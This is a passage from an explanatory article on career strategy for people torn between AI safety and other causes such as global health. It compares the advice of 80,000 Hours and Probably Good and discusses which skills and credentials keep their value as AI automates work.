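Todd suggests that people who are unsure about working on AI try it for five years. He argues that AI will be important even without AGI, and that learning about it "most likely won't set you back", because people can probably return to their previous path. If he is right, people whose cause priorities might change have little to lose by trying AI.

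The primer has no data on people who left AI work and returned to their previous field, but average earnings give a rough idea of what they might lose. US earnings grow by about 3.3 per cent a year between the ages of 25 and 34, so someone who returned after five years having gained nothing useful would earn about 15 per cent less than if they had stayed. Most people would gain something useful, so the typical loss is probably smaller. A programmer or operations manager might lose nothing. But an academic who stopped publishing in their field could find it very hard to return, and someone who left global health would have missed five years of building contacts there.

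People would also be most likely to leave AI when AI experience was worth least. If progress stalled, many others might leave at the same time and compete for the same jobs. Ord warns that if many years pass without transformative effects, people may see the ideas of those who worked on AI risk as discredited. Todd cautions that the subject is polarised, and that anyone who becomes prominent in it will meet people who think their work is deeply wrong. But he points out that many AI jobs pay well or lead to well-paid backup options, and a slowdown would not make general skills in engineering or policy useless.

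Todd's claim is also only about the effect on a person's career. Someone who spends five years on AI and then decides that factory farming matters more may be no worse off professionally, but they will not have spent those years helping animals. The claim is probably right for people with transferable skills. It is much less likely to be right for people who would leave a career that is hard to re-enter, or who already have a strong opportunity in another cause.

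### Objections to the shift

Some objections to 80,000 Hours' decision were about what other causes would lose. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that newer, smaller projects could not quickly replace an adviser that had spent 13 years building trust across many causes. The commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its broad service and launch the AI work under another name. The commenter also argued that if AGI is close, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whatever they think about AI.

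80,000 Hours agreed about the experts and said a separate website remained possible. But it mainly had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, which it felt did not reflect how urgent AI was. It accepted that it might reach fewer of its traditional readers. Binksmith, replying for 80,000 Hours, said its career guide and planning template should still be useful whatever cause a person prefers.

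Others objected to how 80,000 Hours made the decision. *80 000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, a forum post by a self-described newcomer, said the shift might be justified but criticised a lack of transparency and community input. 80,000 Hours said it published its strategy partly so that others could assess it and adjust their own plans. In response to the charge that the organisation was treating the question of which cause matters most as settled, Koehler said that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

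One commenter asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to reversing the shift if short timelines proved wrong. For example, it could promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a set amount, or if models had not reached a set benchmark score by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had already said it would identify signs that the strategy was failing and might reconsider if it received new information about AI's likely path. It also said its threshold for changing course would be reasonably high, but gave no figures or dates.

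It has since moved its AGI forecast later without changing the strategy. That is defensible, because AGI in 2033 would still be soon enough to justify much of the same work, but it also means outsiders can't tell what would count as being wrong.

### Where the two organisations disagree

80,000 Hours and Probably Good both think AGI within a decade is very plausible. They differ mainly over how to respond to that possibility when it's unclear which cause matters most. 80,000 Hours recommends acting on its best guess that AI is the most pressing problem for most people who can help with it. Probably Good leaves the choice of cause to the reader.

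Much of the remaining difference between 80,000 Hours and Probably Good is in whom they advise, and 80,000 Hours names Probably Good among the organisations serving people in other causes. By either organisation's reasoning, an experienced policy analyst who is convinced that AI is the top priority should probably apply for AI jobs now. A 21-year-old with few skills should usually spend some time building them, and 80,000 Hours accepts that they could do this outside AI.

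80,000 Hours and Probably Good disagree most about someone in their late twenties who has useful skills and is torn between AI safety and global health. 80,000 Hours would suggest trying AI for five years, because the opportunity may not last. Probably Good's general advice points towards work that builds skills for both causes. Short timelines strengthen 80,000 Hours' case only to the extent that this person already thinks AI might be the better cause. If they are unsure whether to put people alive today ahead of the long-run future, an earlier date for AGI will not resolve that.

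Short timelines also matter to people who stay outside AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that people in any cause consider favouring work that produces results sooner, and Todd would delay projects that people could do better in five to ten years with help from advanced AI. Someone in global health might therefore prioritise distributing malaria nets this year over starting a research programme that will report in 2036.

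## Which skills and credentials keep their value

Someone torn between AI safety and global health needs skills that employers in both fields want. They also need skills that employers will still want once AI does more of the work. A skill can have either of these properties without the other, although people often call skills "transferable" as if the two were the same.

Accounting skills stay useful when a person changes cause, because every charity needs accounts. An accountant can move from an AI safety organisation to a malaria charity with little retraining. But AI can do much of an accountant's work, and 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of the 2026 guide, lists accountancy among the professions people shouldn't now train for without thinking seriously about AI.

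Expertise in AI chips should become more valuable as AI spreads, because controlling who can buy the best chips is one way to govern AI, and people working on AI risks know far less about hardware than about software. But if you later switched to global health, a malaria charity would have almost no use for it.

### How AI changes what a skill is worth

AI can take over part of a job and still make the person doing it more valuable. Cash machines cut the number of clerks in an average US bank branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total employment of clerks rose for two decades before online banking reduced it. Radiologists may be at the earlier stage, when employment is still rising. A study of 14 radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, so AI that reads scans speeds up only part of the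 job. US employment of radiologists rose from 29,530 in 2021 to 31,960 in 2023. Today's AI is much more capable than the AI of 2023, so these figures don't show that employment will keep rising.

80,000 Hours recommends choosing skills that are valuable now and meet at least two of four conditions:

- AI finds the work hard, because it is messy, takes months or years, or needs human judgement.
- The skill complements AI, as directing and checking AI systems does.
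- People would use far more of what the skill produces if it became cheaper.
- Other people need a long time to learn it.

A tailor's skill at making bespoke Neapolitan suits may hold its value, but better AI does nothing to increase it. Data-centre electricians do better because AI companies need them and other workers can't retrain quickly for the job. In Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, electricians earn 37 per cent more than the national average.

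The four conditions predict wages better than they predict how much good a person can do. The third condition depends on customers who can pay for more. Most families who need malaria nets can't, so if AI halves the cost of planning a distribution, a charity will hire more planners only if donors fund more distributions.

A skill's value may also rise for some years and then collapse. The research institute Epoch AI modelled a scenario in which AI could do 10 per cent of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. In the model, wages rose tenfold by about 2037, then fell to zero. If people remained necessary for just 1 per cent of tasks, wages kept rising indefinitely. Either way, nobody training today can safely assume that a skill will hold its value steadily for 40 years, which favours skills that are quick to learn. 80,000 Hours therefore considers eight years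 of medical school much riskier than it used to be.

### Seven options after a change of cause

The entries below are for someone who chooses an option with AI safety in mind, then moves to global health or biosecurity (preventing pandemics and the misuse of biology). They are inferences from what each option teaches, not measurements of people who moved.

| Option | What carries over | What the person loses |
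|---|---|---|
| Management consulting | Analysis, presentation skills and a well-known employer's name | Knowledge of clients' industries and most contacts |
| Operations at a small organisation | Hiring, budgeting and setting up systems | Familiarity with AI safety's funders and job candidates |
| Quantitative degree | Statistics for health trials and models of epidemics | Very little, but the new subject takes time to learn |
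| Machine-learning PhD | Programming and the analysis of health or genetic data | Much of the value of expertise in one research topic |
| AI safety fellowship | Research practice and, in biosecurity, some contacts | A credential that few global health employers know |
| Information security | Protection of patient records or dangerous biological data | Knowledge of how AI companies protect their models |
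| Policy work | Knowledge of how governments make laws and budgets | Expertise in AI regulation and contacts who work only on AI |

Consulting is worth more in some causes than in others. In an older article, 80,000 Hours estimated that someone with an offer from a top firm had at least a 65 per cent chance of finding a better option by searching more widely. Consultants learn mostly about large companies in their clients' industries, while most of the organisations 80,000 Hours recommended were nonprofits with fewer than 50 staff. It was more positive about consulting for people going into global health, where it thought unusual specialist knowledge and contacts mattered less. So a graduate leaning towards global health has a better reason to take the job than one leaning towards AI safety.

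AI has since weakened the case for consulting. 80,000 Hours now thinks standardised junior white-collar roles are among the easiest for AI to replace, which makes starting at a large, well-known firm less attractive or at least riskier. It still says many people it has advised learned a lot in such jobs and later moved to more meaningful work. Its career review *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)* still praises consulting for keeping "your options open", an aim the 2026 guide criticises.

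The guide's main alternative is a small, growing organisation that performs well. Staff there do whatever needs doing, so they learn to run projects, hire people and fix problems, and they can be promoted sooner. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with one manager for every five junior employees. If managers stay nine years and juniors stay three, an average of 0.33 management jobs open up during a junior's time there, so each of the five has about a 1 in 15 chance of promotion. If the organisation doubles in size every three years, growth adds one more opening and the current manager's chance of moving up adds 0.25, which raises each junior's chance to about 32 per cent (1.58 ÷ 5).

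The calculation assumes that the organisation keeps growing and fills every post from within. Many small organisations are dysfunctional or run out of money, and an unknown employer's name adds little to a CV. Small nonprofits are particularly risky because they can survive by telling donors a good story even when their work is poor. Someone who may change cause should therefore aim for results that an outsider can check, such as hiring ten people or running a conference.

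Operations skills transfer easily between causes. Todd told 80,000 Hours that many organisations it considers impactful list operations among their biggest shortages, and that people from business or almost any other field might have the skills. AI is automating routine administration, but someone still has to decide whom to hire or what to do when a supplier fails. Operations teams may shrink even as the number of organisations grows, so junior administrators are at greater risk than people who already manage operations.

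Some degrees make it easier to change fields than others. People who have studied mathematics can move into economics, physics, biology or machine learning, but 80,000 Hours says the reverse is not true. Economists can also move into other social sciences and public policy more easily than people in those fields can move into economics. An undergraduate who is unsure which cause to work on can therefore keep more options open by studying mathematics first and biology later.

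Mathematics does less well on the automation test. AI companies train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in mathematics and coding. A graduate who can only solve well-defined problems is therefore competing with AI where it is strongest. The economist David Deming found that jobs needing mathematical but not social skills, other than those in computing, had grown slowly for decades, while jobs needing both had grown fastest. The graduate might therefore benefit more from combining statistics with experience of explaining results to health officials than from another year of pure mathematics.

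A machine-learning PhD develops the same quantitative skills further but takes longer. US doctoral students finish a median of 5.7 years after starting their programme, so someone who starts in 2027 would typically finish around the end of 2032. In Todd's medium scenario, AI automates AI research in the early 2030s. The parts of research that AI can't yet do may become very valuable before then, but a student could graduate just as that period ends. Todd still recommends the field for its good backup options, and high salaries in industry would let someone who changed cause donate instead. For someone who mainly wants technical skills, a one- or two-year master's is less risky.

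AI safety fellowships usually last between three months and two years, so people who change their minds lose much less time. But the fellowship may count for little elsewhere. Applicants to the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, for example, need a graduate degree, a place on a doctoral programme or at least three years' professional experience in a related field. A 22-year-old whose only experience is a few months of AI safety research would not qualify.

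Information security does well on both tests in biosecurity and less well in global health. 80,000 Hours worries about the theft of both new biotechnologies and advanced AI systems, and companies of every kind pay for the skill. Global health charities also need to protect patient data, but few of them employ specialists. Someone who switched to global health might do more good by keeping a commercial job and donating.

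Policy work can serve two causes from the start. Elena, one of the guide's examples, was studying for a technical degree and wanted to work on either AI or biosecurity. She spent a summer in Washington meeting everyone she could, and one meeting led to an internship in the executive branch. At 21 she was working on pandemic prevention at the White House. Her contacts and knowledge of government would have been useful for AI too. However, someone who works for a politician becomes associated with one party, and when the other party wins, that can affect their career more than changing causes would. AI may take over much of the routine analysis, but 80,000 Hours expects citizens to want people making the decisions for some time.

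### Where the two organisations' lists overlap

80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* lists ten options for people starting their careers. Seven would be useful in most causes: policy and political skills, information security, organisation building, communications and community building, forecasting, entrepreneurship, and earning to give. Machine-learning engineering and research partly carry over, depending on the topic. Only expertise in AI hardware is of little use outside AI.

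Probably Good's examples of flexible capital, as adapted by Christians for Impact, were a prestigious degree, a well-known employer and mathematics. The lists overlap most directly on mathematics, because it underlies machine learning, forecasting and much research, and 80,000 Hours' guide also recommends applied mathematics. Working at a well-known company can also teach people how to build organisations, though Todd would prefer that they join a startup that applies AI.

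Two of Probably Good's three examples are credentials, which help a person get hired in a new field, while 80,000 Hours mostly lists skills they can use once hired. Someone changing causes needs both. A graduate who followed 80,000 Hours' list could gain most of what Probably Good recommends by choosing one of the seven broad options and an employer known in other fields.

### What happens to specialists later

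Research on careers in one industry suggests that the best mix of skills changes as people advance. *Dynamic Demands Versus Durable Skills* (Chattopadhyay, Won and Bidwell, 2026) studied 945 scientists who had applied for patents while working at 20 large pharmaceutical companies. It matched their patent applications to their LinkedIn job histories up to 2021 and ranked job titles on an 11-step ladder from scientist to chief executive.

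The researchers measured specialisation by squaring the share of a scientist's patent applications in each broad technical class and adding up the squares. A scientist with all ten applications in one class scores 1. One with seven in one class and three in another scores 0.58 (0.49 + 0.09), close to the sample average. They estimated how a scientist's score related to the chance of promotion in the following year, allowing for experience, current rank, number of patents and other differences.

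| Type of promotion | Change in promotion rate for a scientist 0.21 points more specialised |
|---|---|
| Within scientific jobs | +13.9 per cent |
| Into a first management job | +24.2 per cent |
| Within management | −6.5 per cent |

A gap of 0.21 points is one standard deviation, a typical difference between scientists. The percentages are relative. For a scientist with the sample's average chance of promotion, about 5 per cent a year, an increase of 13.9 per cent raises that chance to about 5.7 per cent.

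Chattopadhyay and colleagues think that specialists advance early because they produce more, and that managers need broader knowledge and contacts to coordinate other people's work. Specialists who became managers did try to broaden out, but those who had been more specialised before promotion still tended to progress more slowly, and broadening afterwards had no clear effect. In a separate experiment, 100 people with graduate degrees chose between a specialist and a generalist with otherwise equal records. They preferred the generalist for a director's job 76 per cent of the time, but showed no clear preference for a senior scientist's job.

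The study measures promotion, not social impact or the effect of changing cause. It is also correlational, so scientists who wanted to lead may have chosen broader projects. That would not easily explain, however, why specialists were more likely to get their first management job. About 85 per cent of the jobs were at the same 20 companies, and everyone in the sample had at least two patent applications. The results support specialising early to get established in research. They also suggest that someone who hopes to run an organisation should work on a second topic before becoming a manager. Having a second topic would also help with a change of cause.

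Byun and Raffiee (2023), whom Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite, found that generalists did better than specialists after losing their jobs, a situation closer to a change of cause. Someone who chooses to change cause can prepare before resigning, so specialists may be at less of a disadvantage.

### Three people who changed fields

Jess Whittlestone moved from philosophy to AI policy. As a student, she was most interested in the philosophy of mind, but she did not see how she could have a large impact as a philosopher. Her training in careful argument probably helped with AI ethics, and her job at the Behavioural Insights Team taught her how governments use evidence. *TIME* later named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. Todd tells her story to 80,000 Hours mainly to show that people can become interested in a subject after they start working on it.

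Bilal Chughtai's move from cosmology to interpretability fits the one-way pattern of people moving from mathematics into other fields. He had done well in mathematics as an undergraduate and could build on it when he changed field. He left cosmology after a week, so he spent little time on specialised training. Several years later he applied for PhDs again, this time in machine learning.

Megan Cansfield kept more of her original subject. Her knowledge of China helped her get the job at the US Embassy in Beijing, which gave her experience in government. In 2024, before her fellowship in AI governance, she advised the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on working with other countries and NGOs, according to 80,000 Hours. AI can now do much routine translation, so her language skills alone may be worth less. Her understanding of how China and the United States deal with each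 other should stay useful for longer, and it could also help in negotiations on pandemics.

80,000 Hours chose all three as successes, and all three moved towards AI, so their careers are weak evidence of how easily people can leave it. Two others changed fields without going into AI, though neither started in AI safety: Rashida Polk, the nurse who went into pandemic policy, and Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who used her social media following to campaign for nuclear power.

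Leaving the AI field could well be harder than joining it. 80,000 Hours says that few people in AI governance have more than a couple of years' experience, so newcomers can reach the front of the field quickly. A newcomer to global health has to compete with people who have worked in it for decades. If Chughtai moved to global health, he would keep his mathematics, his programming and the credential of having worked at Google DeepMind, but he would need new contacts and a lot of new knowledge. An AI policy specialist who moved to biosecurity policy would probably lose less, because many of the same officials and legislators deal with both.
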